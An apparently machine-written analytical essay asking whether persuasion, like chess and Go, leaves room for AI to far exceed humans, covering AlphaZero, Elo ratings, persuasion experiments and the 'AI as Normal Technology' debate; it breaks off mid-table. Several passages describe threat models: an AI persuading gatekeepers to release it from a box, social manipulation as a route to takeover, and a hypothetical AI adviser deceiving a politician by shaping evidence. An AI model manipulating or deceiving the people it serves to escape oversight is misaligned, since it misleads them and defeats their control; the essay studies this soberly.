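# Whether persuasion is an open-ended skill like chess or Go

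## What chess and Go programs achieved, and what "open-ended" means

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes or does by communicating with them, while they remain free to refuse. This includes both honest argument and manipulation, but not force or payment. The persuader is the party making the attempt, and the listener is the person they are trying to influence.

Language models can now act as persuaders, which raises the question of how good a persuader can become. Chess and Go are the usual comparison. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and about twenty years later Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Go player Ke Jie. In both games, programs kept improving after no human could beat them. If persuasion is the same kind of skill, AI systems may become far more persuasive than any salesman or politician has been.

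*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by a contributor to a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, treats persuasion as an ordinary trainable skill and "weakly" predicts that machines can exceed the best humans at it. It says such a system would give whoever controlled it unprecedented political power. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts nearly the opposite, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. It regards chess as one of relatively few mental tasks in which human limits, especially of speed, leave machines so much room to do better. It also expects advanced AI to be much easier to control if worries about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

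### How a game program gets stronger

A chess program chooses its move by searching through possible continuations. These multiply too fast for any program to follow them all to the end of the game, so it stops partway and gives the position it has reached a number that estimates which side stands better. For decades, programmers wrote this evaluation by hand. Stockfish, for many years among the strongest chess programs, added up weighted scores for material, pawn structure, king safety and many other features, and searched tens of millions of positions a second.

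AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned how to evaluate positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, where −1 is a loss and +1 is a win. During training, the program simulated 800 lines of play before each move. Each simulation started from the current position and favoured moves that the network rated as likely, that had led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations had seldom tried. The program then used the number of visits to each move to calculate a second set of probabilities, **π**, which tend to be better than **p** because they take the simulated play into account.

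The remaining ingredient is self-play, in which a program improves by playing copies of itself. AlphaZero played both sides of a game until the rules produced a result *z*: a win, a draw or a loss. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to make the following quantity smaller:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term grows as the network's prediction of the winner gets worse. The second grows as its move probabilities move further from those the search produced, and the third penalizes extreme parameter values. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better targets to train on. The loop starts from random play and uses only the rules, with no human games.

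Silver and colleagues ran this procedure separately on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and then tested each resulting program in a 100-game match at one minute a move. The opponents in chess and shogi were world-champion programs. The opponent in Go was a version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, that had trained for three days. DeepMind also had a stronger version that had trained for much longer.

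| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | none | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games and 64 more trained the network. In their match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so AlphaZero's better evaluation of positions made up for searching roughly a thousand times fewer of them.

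Stockfish's developers added a neural network to the program in 2020 and dropped its handwritten evaluation in 2023. They decide whether to accept a change to the code by playing tens of thousands of games between the new version and the old. Volunteers' computers have played more than ten billion of these games so far.

### Ratings, and the distance to the best humans

Players and programmers express strength as an Elo rating, a number from which one can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

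expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5. For a gap of 800 points the exponent is −2, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99: the stronger player should collect 99 points from 100 games. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the exponential function in place of the power of ten, which would turn the same gap into 0.88. The power of ten is the standard form.)

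Magnus Carlsen leads the international chess federation's December 2026 rating list with 2804, followed by Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura with 2792 each (Sportal.bg, *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, 2026). *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) rates the chess program, or engine, Stockfish 18 at 3612 when it runs on a single processor. That is 808 points above Carlsen, which by the formula gives the program an expected score of 0.99 against him.

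However, the subtraction is not strictly legitimate, because a rating describes a player's results against others in the same pool, and engines almost never play rated humans. Engine ratings also vary between lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the same Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, each for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions. Pohl (2026), who runs independent engine tests, fixes one version of Stockfish at 3854 and measures all other ratings from there. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because in his view realistic human-scale numbers ceased to exist once engines became superhuman.

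Handicap games give more direct evidence. In August 2014 Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5, which played without its opening library or endgame tables. An older chess program helped him in two games, and in the other two he had the white pieces and an extra pawn. Stockfish won each half of the match 1.5 to 0.5. Four games are a small sample, but the Stockfish on Schüle's list is thirteen major versions newer. The margin over humans is certainly large, though nobody can state it to the nearest hundred points.

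### Perfect play, draws and diminishing returns

The margin is large, but it cannot grow forever. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². Both numbers are too large for any computer to work through, but they are finite. The games also involve no chance and no hidden information, and their rules prevent endless repetition. Every position therefore has a definite value under best play by both sides, which could in principle be found by working backwards from finished games.

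Endgame tablebases hold the optimal move for every chess position with up to six pieces, and for some with seven, according to Silver and colleagues. The skill ceiling, the level beyond which more ability no longer improves results, is therefore known for these positions. A program with a tablebase already plays them perfectly, so a faster computer or a better method couldn't improve its results.

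The ceiling for the full game is unknown, though specialists generally believe that best play by both sides ends in a draw. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the rating scale. Suppose a perfect player meets an engine that makes a losing mistake in only one game out of ten and draws the rest. The perfect player scores 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of just 35 Elo points, even though no stronger player could exist. AlphaZero lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish, yet its score of 64 out of 100 amounts to a lead of about 100 points.

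Draws are now the most common result when engines play each other. In the 243,600 fast games behind the *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025), 64.5% ended in a draw. The leading engines' ratings have also converged. On the first of the two CCRL lists that Banks reports, only 33 points separate the top eight programs, so the leader would expect to score about 0.55 points per game against the eighth. One explanation is that the best programs are approaching perfect play. Another is that their developers use similar methods and have the same kinds of blind spots, while the draws hide the remaining differences between programs. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

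In a finite game, the returns to search must eventually fall to zero, as they already have in tablebase positions. How quickly they fall before that is an open question. Silver and colleagues plotted playing strength against thinking time and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did, which means that the value of further search depends on the evaluation guiding it as well as on the amount of search. Gains from training also seem to slow. After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It needed 21 days to match the next strong version, AlphaGo Master, and 40 to surpass every earlier one. These figures are consistent with diminishing returns but don't measure them, because the gains in strength between milestones were not equal.

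### Three claims inside "open-ended"

Chess and Go are therefore open-ended in the sense that further ability, practice or computing power kept producing better results far beyond the level of the best humans. They are not open-ended in the stronger sense of growth without limit. The comparison with persuasion makes sense only with the weaker meaning, which combines three claims that can be true or false independently.

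One is about headroom, the distance between the best humans and the skill ceiling. Noughts and crosses has none, since any attentive adult can play it perfectly. Chess turned out to have a great deal. Grandmasters in 1990 were hundreds of rating points below the ceiling, but nobody could have worked this out from the quality of human play.

A further claim is that more computing power keeps increasing skill. Room for improvement does not guarantee this, because far better strategies may exist that no known method of training or search will find. In chess and Go the methods existed, and they worked for decades. Silver and colleagues observe that chess programs progressed steadily beyond human level throughout the twenty years after Deep Blue.

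The last claim is that more skilled players reliably win. A strong backgammon player loses many single games to the dice because backgammon has irreducible error, the part of an outcome that no amount of skill can predict or control. Chess has almost none, so a player rated 800 points higher scores 99% of the available points. But even in chess, a player wins only if the opponent makes mistakes. As opponents approach perfect play, additional skill produces mostly draws.

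In persuasion, headroom would mean that some possible persuader is far more effective than the best human one. Returns to computing power would mean that larger models, more training or more deliberation over each message keep moving AI systems towards that level. Reliable conversion would mean that better messages regularly change minds. A system might make better arguments than any human advocate and still not change most listeners' minds, so evidence about the quality of its arguments is not enough to determine how much power it would have over listeners.

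### What the games supply that a conversation may not

Four features of chess and Go made the programs' progress possible, and it is not obvious that persuasion shares any of them.

The rules of chess and Go are fixed and fully known, so AlphaZero could simulate exactly the position that any sequence of moves would produce. This lets search look twenty moves ahead without the simulated positions becoming inaccurate. A persuader planning a conversation has no comparable rule for predicting what the listener will say next.

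The rules also define a win without reference to anyone's opinion. The position on the board determines whether a player is in checkmate, and a scoring procedure settles a finished game of Go. AlphaZero's training required the results of tens of millions of games, and each could be determined from the rules instantly and without error. It is much harder to establish whether a listener has changed their mind, and the listener's own report is often the only evidence.

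A chess player must keep playing or lose the game, and must move even when every legal move makes the position worse, a situation called zugzwang. Engines therefore don't need skill at holding an opponent's attention. Most don't need a theory of the particular opponent either, because a good move is good against anybody, though a few have settings for exploiting weaker opponents.

Finally, the programs can play unlimited practice games at almost no risk. Forty-four million games in nine hours is more than 1,300 games a second, and nobody is harmed when the program plays badly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts this with self-driving cars. Their developers followed a similar loop, in which better technology gathered better data and the data improved the technology, but it took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Practice on human listeners is also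 slower than practice on a simulated board, and it burdens the people involved.

### How researchers measure persuasion

There is no checkmate in persuasion, so experimenters have to construct a score. The commonest one is the persuasive effect: the average shift in agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group, in percentage points (pp). Participants read a statement, such as a proposal to raise a tax, and rate how far they agree with it. The researchers then assign them at random either to an encounter with the persuader or to a control group, which has no conversation or one about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and

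persuasive effect = average final agreement in the persuaded group − average final agreement in the control group

If both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 51, the effect is 7 percentage points. The control group matters because people's answers move a little between ratings even when nobody argues with them. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much to begin with.

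The measure has limits that a chess result does not. An effect of 7 pp could mean that every listener moved by seven points, or that one in ten moved by seventy and the rest not at all, and these would be very different kinds of power. Because the scale is bounded, listeners who start at 50 cannot move by more than 50 points, however good the persuader is. Giving a rating does not commit the listener to anything, and a rating given minutes after a conversation does not show whether the change lasts, so some experimenters ask again weeks later.

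Other tests try to attach a cost or consequence to being persuaded. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses a set of persuasion tests from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, an earlier study of language models' abilities. In some of them, participants only said whether they believed a claim after talking to the model. In others, the model tried to persuade them to give a £20 bonus to charity. The essay objects that people often donate to charity unprompted, so even these tests reveal little about persuading someone to do something dangerous or against their interests. The objection is fair, but low-stakes tests also cannot show that high-stakes persuasion is impossible.

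Researchers can also count changes of mind in a natural setting. Eagleman describes an experiment in which a Swiss team had language models argue, without disclosing that they were AI, on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite challenges. The team counted a success whenever the original poster publicly acknowledged a change of mind. This comes closer to a win in a game, since each exchange has a yes-or-no result. But the posters had asked for counter-arguments, and conceding publicly is partly forum etiquette. These success rates can't be converted into shifts in percentage points, or the reverse, because the two measure different things.

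Persuasive effects do not convert into Elo ratings. An Elo rating compares players with one another, while a persuasive effect compares listeners who heard the persuader with listeners who did not. Suppose two persuaders have average effects of 10 and 10.5 percentage points. With enough listeners in each comparison, the second would win almost every time, and the Elo formula would turn that record into a lead of several hundred points, even though the second persuader moved listeners only half a percentage point more on average.

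## The case that persuasion keeps rewarding greater skill

The idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could talk people into almost anything is much older than ChatGPT. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, responded to a proposal to keep a powerful AI safe by sealing it in a computer with a single text channel to its programmers. He wrote that the AI would just persuade them to release it, because "humans are not secure". He then played the AI in two private chats of at least two hours, each with a volunteer as the gatekeeper. He refuses to say how he persuaded the volunteers to release him, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

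The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the idea more systematically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that might matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The AI would use it to escape human control, win support and steer people's decisions. An AI that lacked social skills might still develop them if it was good enough at AI research. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so a program could beat every human persuader one at a time and still not qualify.

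The best-known forecast comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) partly supports his forecast. If persuasion is open-ended, greater skill should continue to bring better results even after AI surpasses the experts, and five arguments support this further claim.

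### Searching for the best message

A chess program compares many moves before it plays one, and a persuader could do the same with messages if it had a model of the listener good enough to predict their effects. More computing power would let it compare more messages and usually find a better one, so its messages should keep getting more persuasive as computing power grows.

A simple case shows how much more persuasive. Suppose the effects of possible messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the persuader's predictions have a correlation of *r* with the true effects. If it drafts *n* messages and sends the one with the highest prediction, then on average

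gain over a randomly chosen draft = *r* × σ × *e*(*n*)

Here *e*(*n*) is the average highest value among *n* draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. If σ is 2 percentage points and *r* is 0.5, choosing among 100 drafts gains 2.5 points and choosing among 10,000 gains 3.9, so searching 100 times as many drafts adds less than 1.5 points. Perfect predictions, with *r* at 1, would double the gain in both cases.

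So the argument depends heavily on the model of the listener, which a persuader has to learn from people or from language models standing in for them.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes two programs that Meta built for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. One learned only by playing against itself, in a version of the game without talking. It surpassed humans in two-player games but did extremely badly among programs trained on human games. The other, Cicero, predicted what the other players intended and based its private messages on those predictions. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Modelling the listener can evidently help a persuader, but practising against copies of itself may prepare it poorly for listeners who differ from those copies.

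This argument supports the claim that more computing power makes persuasion more effective, which is one of the three claims inside "open-ended". It doesn't settle how much headroom there is, because even a perfect search would gain little if the best possible message were hardly more persuasive than an ordinary one.

### Combining the best human persuaders

*My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists very different kinds of exceptional persuader, including the charmer Bill Clinton, the statesman Otto von Bismarck, the guru-like Steve Jobs and the beloved celebrity Taylor Swift. Most people have been won over by someone, if not by Jobs then perhaps by a favourite writer who seems persuasive only because she thinks so clearly. A system that could learn what each of these people does, and tell which approach suits which listener, would persuade far more listeners than any one of them.

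How much a system would gain from combining human persuaders depends on how much their audiences overlap. Suppose ten persuaders each win over a different tenth of the population. A system that picks the right one for each listener wins over everybody, although it never does better with a given listener than the best human for that listener. If all ten win over the same tenth, combining them gains nothing.

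It also doesn't follow that if everyone is susceptible to someone about something, everyone is susceptible to someone about any topic the persuader chooses. A fan may buy the shoes a singer wears but ignore her views on religion, and perhaps no human could change the fan's mind about religion.

Not all the abilities transfer, either. *levels of superpersuasion*, an essay that grades how strong AI persuasion might become, points out that human persuasion often involves an exchange. An employer can offer money and status, and even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car. An AI system has none of this to offer by default. But the essay argues that greater intelligence would give it a lot that people want, such as excellent advice or the ability to run a company much better than people can.

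*My Takeaways From AI 2027* also argues that the ceiling is above even the best humans. It places Clinton at the far end of a bell curve for charisma, like the sprinter Usain Bolt on the curve for speed. If nature had capped running at 15 miles an hour, many athletes would be bunched at that speed. Instead, Bolt stands out, which suggests that his record reflects how many humans there have been. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit of charisma fell exactly at the level of the most charismatic human. Yudkowsky made a similar point about intelligence in general in 2008, and the magazine Skeptic quotes him asking how likely it is that AI would cross the whole gap "from amoeba to village idiot" and then stop at human genius.

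The comparison with running leaves out the listener. The track doesn't resist a faster runner, but a persuader's result depends on another mind, which may limit what extra skill can achieve. Talent could then follow a bell curve while results bunched together, with brilliant speakers winning over nearly the same people as good ones. Ruling this out would require the distribution of results as well as that of charisma. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a related doubt about Bostrom's book from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to humans as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks whether the relation might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse, where a large difference in brain size brings no comparable difference in power.

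Combining human persuaders gives a reason to expect some room for greater skill across a whole population, provided their audiences differ. The bell curve gives a weaker reason to expect more room, and it doesn't show how much.

### More practice than any human gets

*levels of superpersuasion* guesses that most people spend no more than about 1% of their time working at being persuasive. A language model has something like expert training in everything, so it could end up more persuasive than most people even with some disadvantages.

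Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, estimates what it would cost to give a model deliberate practice at persuasion. People paid $20 an hour could chat with the model for ten minutes and then report their opinions. A budget of $100 million would buy 30 million such conversations, while a person who had ten a day for fifty years would have about 180,000. Barnes also suspects that persuading most people depends less on carefully constructed argument than on fairly standard tactics, some rhetorical flourish and a convincing show of empathy and shared identity, all of which machine learning should handle well.

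The practice may even happen by accident. Barnes warns that companies that train models on simple customer feedback will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear. Altman expressed a similar concern in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025, where he worried more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

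The premise about practice, however, compares a model with ordinary people. Trial lawyers, fundraisers and politicians practise for much more than 1% of their time, so the argument alone does not show that a model would surpass the best of them. The quality of the practice also matters, and the written record shows what persuaders said much more often than whether it worked. Barnes acknowledges that opinions reported just after a conversation are a flawed training signal, and that evidence of lasting change is harder to collect in quantity. She also concedes that evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people.

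Like the argument about search, this one mainly supports the claim that more computing power, here used for training, improves persuasion. If there is room for greater skill, the argument is a reason to think machines could reach it, at least until the feedback no longer distinguishes a good persuader from a better one.

### Inconsistent preferences

Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, Paris to London, and London to Rome. A travel agent can repeatedly exchange his ticket for one he prefers, charging a small fee each time, until he has his original ticket back and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump. Real people's preferences may not be this circular, but many people want lower taxes, better public services and less public debt all at once. A persuader who sees the conflict can choose which of these wishes to bring up. On this argument, nobody's preferences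 are fully consistent, so everybody has conflicts a persuader can use, and a more perceptive persuader would find more of them.

Having inconsistent preferences does not necessarily make someone exploitable. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about whether advanced AI agents must have consistent preferences, stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems but depend on substantive assumptions, at least one of which it considers likely to be false. The traveller, for example, might notice after one round and stop trading, or see the whole circle coming and refuse the first exchange. A partial answer is that several agents could each make him one offer over a number of years, so that no single exchange looked suspicious.

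When a persuader finds an inconsistency in someone's views, a rival can use it too. If reminding a voter of her tax bill moves her one way, reminding her of the local hospital may move her back. Inconsistency is therefore better evidence that people can be persuaded than that the effect will last.

A more extreme version of the argument, which *levels of superpersuasion* considers but does not accept, compares brains to neural networks. Someone who knows a neural network's internal parameters can construct innocent-looking inputs that force it to give a particular output. If brains work similarly, some sequence of words or sounds might trigger a very specific response in a person. According to the essay, it would be very surprising if anyone could control people's behaviour at will this way, partly because the persuader would have to find the sequence and then deliver it in a normal conversation.

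If human persuaders have overlooked some opportunities to persuade, there is room for greater skill. But this does not show that more computing power would find those opportunities, or that using them would work reliably.

### A slight advantage may be enough

If an AI system persuaded one more listener in every hundred than a competent human campaigner would, nobody talking to it would notice anything remarkable. But over ten million conversations, it would win over an extra 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election. Burtell and Woodside note that campaigns now depend on volunteers and costly door-knocking, and that opinions usually spread when some people persuade others. A system that could speak to millions of people individually wouldn't need volunteers or have to rely on people to persuade each other.

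Even an AI system that persuades no better than humans might have a large effect. Barnes argues that personal time limits persuasion today, since friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than brief encounters with strangers do. An AI companion or assistant could give everyone that time. It could persuade people to trust it more than other sources, and the effect of each conversation would only have to last until they came back.

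Barnes roughly estimates the chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce each of three such systems at least a year before AI becomes capable of long-term strategic planning. She gives 15% to an AI that could win this kind of trust from about half the people it talked to, even after warning them that it might lie and show them fake videos. She gives 30% to a companion as influential as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner, and 30% to an assistant that people let filter most of their information. She calls these "very made-up numbers".

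Though otherwise fairly sceptical, *levels of superpersuasion* accepts a version of the same reasoning. The strongest system it considers possible would be about as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders, and would talk to a great many people and adapt to each. But it doubts that tailoring a message to each person would achieve much more than tailoring it to about a hundred types of people, which advertisers and political movements already do to some extent.

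A persuader might target a few powerful people instead of millions of listeners. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right. He once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells him that a long-serving human adviser is secretly undermining him. Reports and messages from constituents seem to confirm this, but the AI has shaped many of them. When he asks for evidence against the claim, the AI shows him the weakest available. It only has to get him to believe one plausible false claim among many true and useful ones, not an obvious falsehood like 1 + 1 = 3.

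Persuasion must be more reliable when it targets one carefully chosen person than when it is repeated across many people. Across millions of conversations, most attempts can fail as long as the average effect is above zero. A single politician either believes the claim or does not, so there is no average to rely on. A patient persuader could get around this by cultivating many ambitious people and concentrating on those who gained power, though it would then have much less control over which powerful people it influenced.

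Either form of the argument needs only a little room for improvement over human persuaders, so it could succeed even if persuasion had a low skill ceiling. It therefore cannot show that persuasion resembles chess. A slight edge over human persuaders may also cancel out if rival campaigns or advisers use equally good systems. A large effect on the outcome would then again require one system to be substantially better than the others.

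## The case that persuasion has a low ceiling

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines could become much more persuasive than the best human persuaders. They accept that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, where a human working with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's move. But they attribute this to human slowness, which they think seldom matters elsewhere because most tasks need neither rapid calculation nor quick reactions. Where a task does need them, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. Games are therefore a misleading guide to how far machines could surpass people at other things.

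Narayanan and Kapoor think that many tasks have high irreducible error, because the events are partly random, and that people already perform close to that limit. They expect that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't cover persuading people to do something that is good for them, or to change an opinion when they lose nothing by changing it. It also compares AI with trained people, particularly teams that have simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction is hard to make precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. This could matter a great deal. If an AI system won over more listeners only because it could keep answering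 their objections indefinitely, people would disagree about whether it had outperformed humans.

### Whether machines win only through speed

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay written in reply, offers a counterexample to the first step. Predicting how a protein folds is not done under time pressure, yet human efforts stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The essay makes a similar point about recent AI systems that have proved theorems on which mathematicians had spent years. In both cases people had reached a limit that was human but not irreducible, and the essay argues that people probably cannot tell which kind of limit they have reached.

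So machines can get far ahead of humans by means other than speed. But laboratories can determine a protein's shape, and AlphaFold had many known shapes to learn from. Persuasion has no comparable set of correct answers, so AlphaFold is stronger evidence against the general claim about human limits than against the claim about persuasion.

Speed may also matter more in persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor assume. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts argue for British policy positions in text conversations. The AI systems' persuasive effect was 4.1 percentage points larger than that of elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters were coached using the AI's methods. The difference fell to zero when the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. Under those limits,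 the AI was only about as persuasive as well-trained humans, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### Noise and skill

Another argument for a low ceiling is that persuasion lacks the features that high-ceiling skills share. A tiny group of people dominates chess and mathematics, which are both formal systems with clear rules, an objective measure of success and little noise. Persuasion happens among people who push back, and whose reactions depend on mood, timing and circumstance, so its ceiling should be much lower.

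History seems consistent with a low ceiling. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, and it is hard to name one who did it repeatedly in very different political systems. Perhaps they were the right people at the right moment. Successful salespeople may also owe their success more to finding willing buyers and making many attempts than to anything they say.

However, noise and a low ceiling are different things. Noughts and crosses has no noise, yet its ceiling is very low. Poker has a high ceiling even though luck decides most single hands. Strong players beat weak ones in the long run, and computer programs have beaten top professionals.

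Suppose a poker player wins 5 chips per 100 hands on average, and luck changes the result of each 100 hands by a standard deviation of 100 chips. After *N* blocks of 100 hands,

expected winnings = 5 × *N*

standard deviation due to luck = 100 × √*N*

The player's expected winnings grow faster than the swings caused by luck. The player has a 52% chance of being ahead after 100 hands, 69% after 10,000 and 94% after 100,000. Yet skill is hard to notice in short sessions. If players' true averages had a standard deviation of 5 chips, skill would explain only about 0.25% (25/10,025) of the variation in their results over 100 hands.

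A political career, like a few hands of poker, has too few trials to separate skill from luck. A politician gifted enough to have a one in ten chance of taking power in any country where he tried would have far better odds than anyone else. But he would succeed in two countries in a row only one time in a hundred, and hardly any politician tries in a second country. The lack of repeat winners is therefore about what one would expect even if talent mattered enormously.

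Irreducible error also affects forecasting and persuasion differently, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat them together. Randomness limits how accurate forecasts can be because a forecaster has to predict each event, but a persuader doesn't have to predict who will be persuaded. A drug can double the number of patients who recover even if no doctor can tell beforehand which ones will. A better message could likewise persuade twice as many people while leaving each person's reaction just as hard to predict. High irreducible error limits how reliably a persuader can win over a particular listener, but it doesn't show that the average effect is close to its maximum.

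### What differences between humans can show

Suppose researchers found that it makes little difference which human does the persuading. It would be tempting to conclude that skill can't achieve much. To see whether this follows, divide the result of a conversation into parts:

change in the listener = overall average + persuader + listener + setting + chance

If the last four parts are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to the total variance, and

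persuader's share = variance due to the persuader / total variance

Suppose the standard deviations are 2 points for persuaders, 12 for listeners, 5 for settings and 15 for chance. The variances are then 4, 144, 25 and 225, which add up to 398, so the persuader's share is about 1%. If somebody then invented a method that moved every listener 20 points further than the average human persuader does, nobody could have predicted it from the four figures, because the persuader figure covers only differences among the persuaders in the study. Similarly, the choice of doctor may have had little effect on whether a patient survived pneumonia before antibiotics, but that was no reason to expect penicillin to fail.

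Results that look like chance may also reflect a failure to find the right argument. Suppose that for each listener, one of ten arguments produces a shift of 20 points and the other nine do nothing. If no human can tell which argument will work, every human persuader averages 2 points. The persuader's share of the variation is then zero, and successes look like luck. But a persuader who could identify the right argument would average 20 points. The variation that researchers can't explain is therefore only an upper limit on irreducible error.

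Human persuaders differ in intelligence, knowledge and training. If these differences hardly affect their results, somewhat more of the same qualities probably won't help much either, which is some evidence for a low ceiling. It is weaker evidence about a persuader with abilities outside the human range, such as recalling facts on almost any subject and writing several paragraphs in seconds.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and a second one for each of the 43 who returned after coaching. The highest of these 318 estimates was 9.9 percentage points, 4.0 points below the AI average. Judging by the spread within each group of humans, a new persuader drawn from any of the groups would have had less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. The statistical model pulls extreme estimates towards the average, so the researchers repeated the analysis without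 this adjustment. Three estimates were then significantly above the AI's, but if all the humans had really been as good as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly above it by chance.

The limit is higher than the best of these humans reached. But a 4-point gap is modest, and one gap isn't enough to tell whether later systems will widen it.

### The best so far and the best possible

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. He suggests that in 1980, people who reasoned like Narayanan and Kapoor would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. In 2010 they would have chosen individual "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, and in 2020 teams of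 them. He argues similarly that someone who knew only their native village could not have predicted how persuasive Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that they had never meant irreducible error was a fixed number. Better polling makes better election forecasts possible, and training helps people use the extra data. In their view, human ability includes the tools people have mastered, so progress in AI can improve human performance as well as AI performance. They deny that forecasting resembles chess, in which huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage. They think the calculations involved in forecasting are simple enough for a trained team with simple tools to get nearly all the accuracy available. It is not obvious that this explanation carries over to persuasion, because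 choosing what to say to a particular listener might benefit from far more computation than estimating the chance of an election result.

The prediction also risks becoming true by definition if the human side may use any AI system, because a person who simply passes on an AI's messages will be exactly as persuasive as the AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares this to Garry Kasparov's defence of teams that combined a human with a chess engine. He was still arguing in 2017 that such teams beat the strongest engines, although by the essay's account the human had stopped contributing anything around 2013. The original prediction mostly avoids this problem because it mentions only simple tools, which excludes leading language models.

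### Evolution

Evolution could explain why people might be near the limit in persuasion even though they were nowhere near it in chess. Human ancestors did not need chess to survive, but they lived in groups where winning people over brought allies, status and partners. Natural selection should therefore have favoured good persuaders, as well as listeners who were hard to talk into things that harmed them. If both happened, the easy improvements in persuasion have already been made, and any further ones would have to work on listeners who are good at resisting it.

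Alexander replies that nothing on the African savanna rewarded people for forecasting as well as possible, so there is no reason to think that humans do. This argument is weaker for persuasion, which surely did matter there. But even strong selection doesn't produce the best possible result. Evolution favoured fast runners for millions of years, and motorcycles are still faster. Human persuaders have a single lifetime of experience and a brain small enough to fit through the birth canal, and selection only required them to do better than their rivals.

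The argument about listeners is harder to dismiss, because a listener's resistance can work against any speaker. But people evolved their defences against other people, and experiments are needed to show how well those defences work against a persuader with different strengths.

### Five levels of persuasive power

People who disagree about the ceiling often have very different feats of persuasion in mind. The essay that grades AI persuasion by strength describes five levels.

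| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Do as well as the best car salesman at the local dealership |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and get someone to devote their life to a cause |
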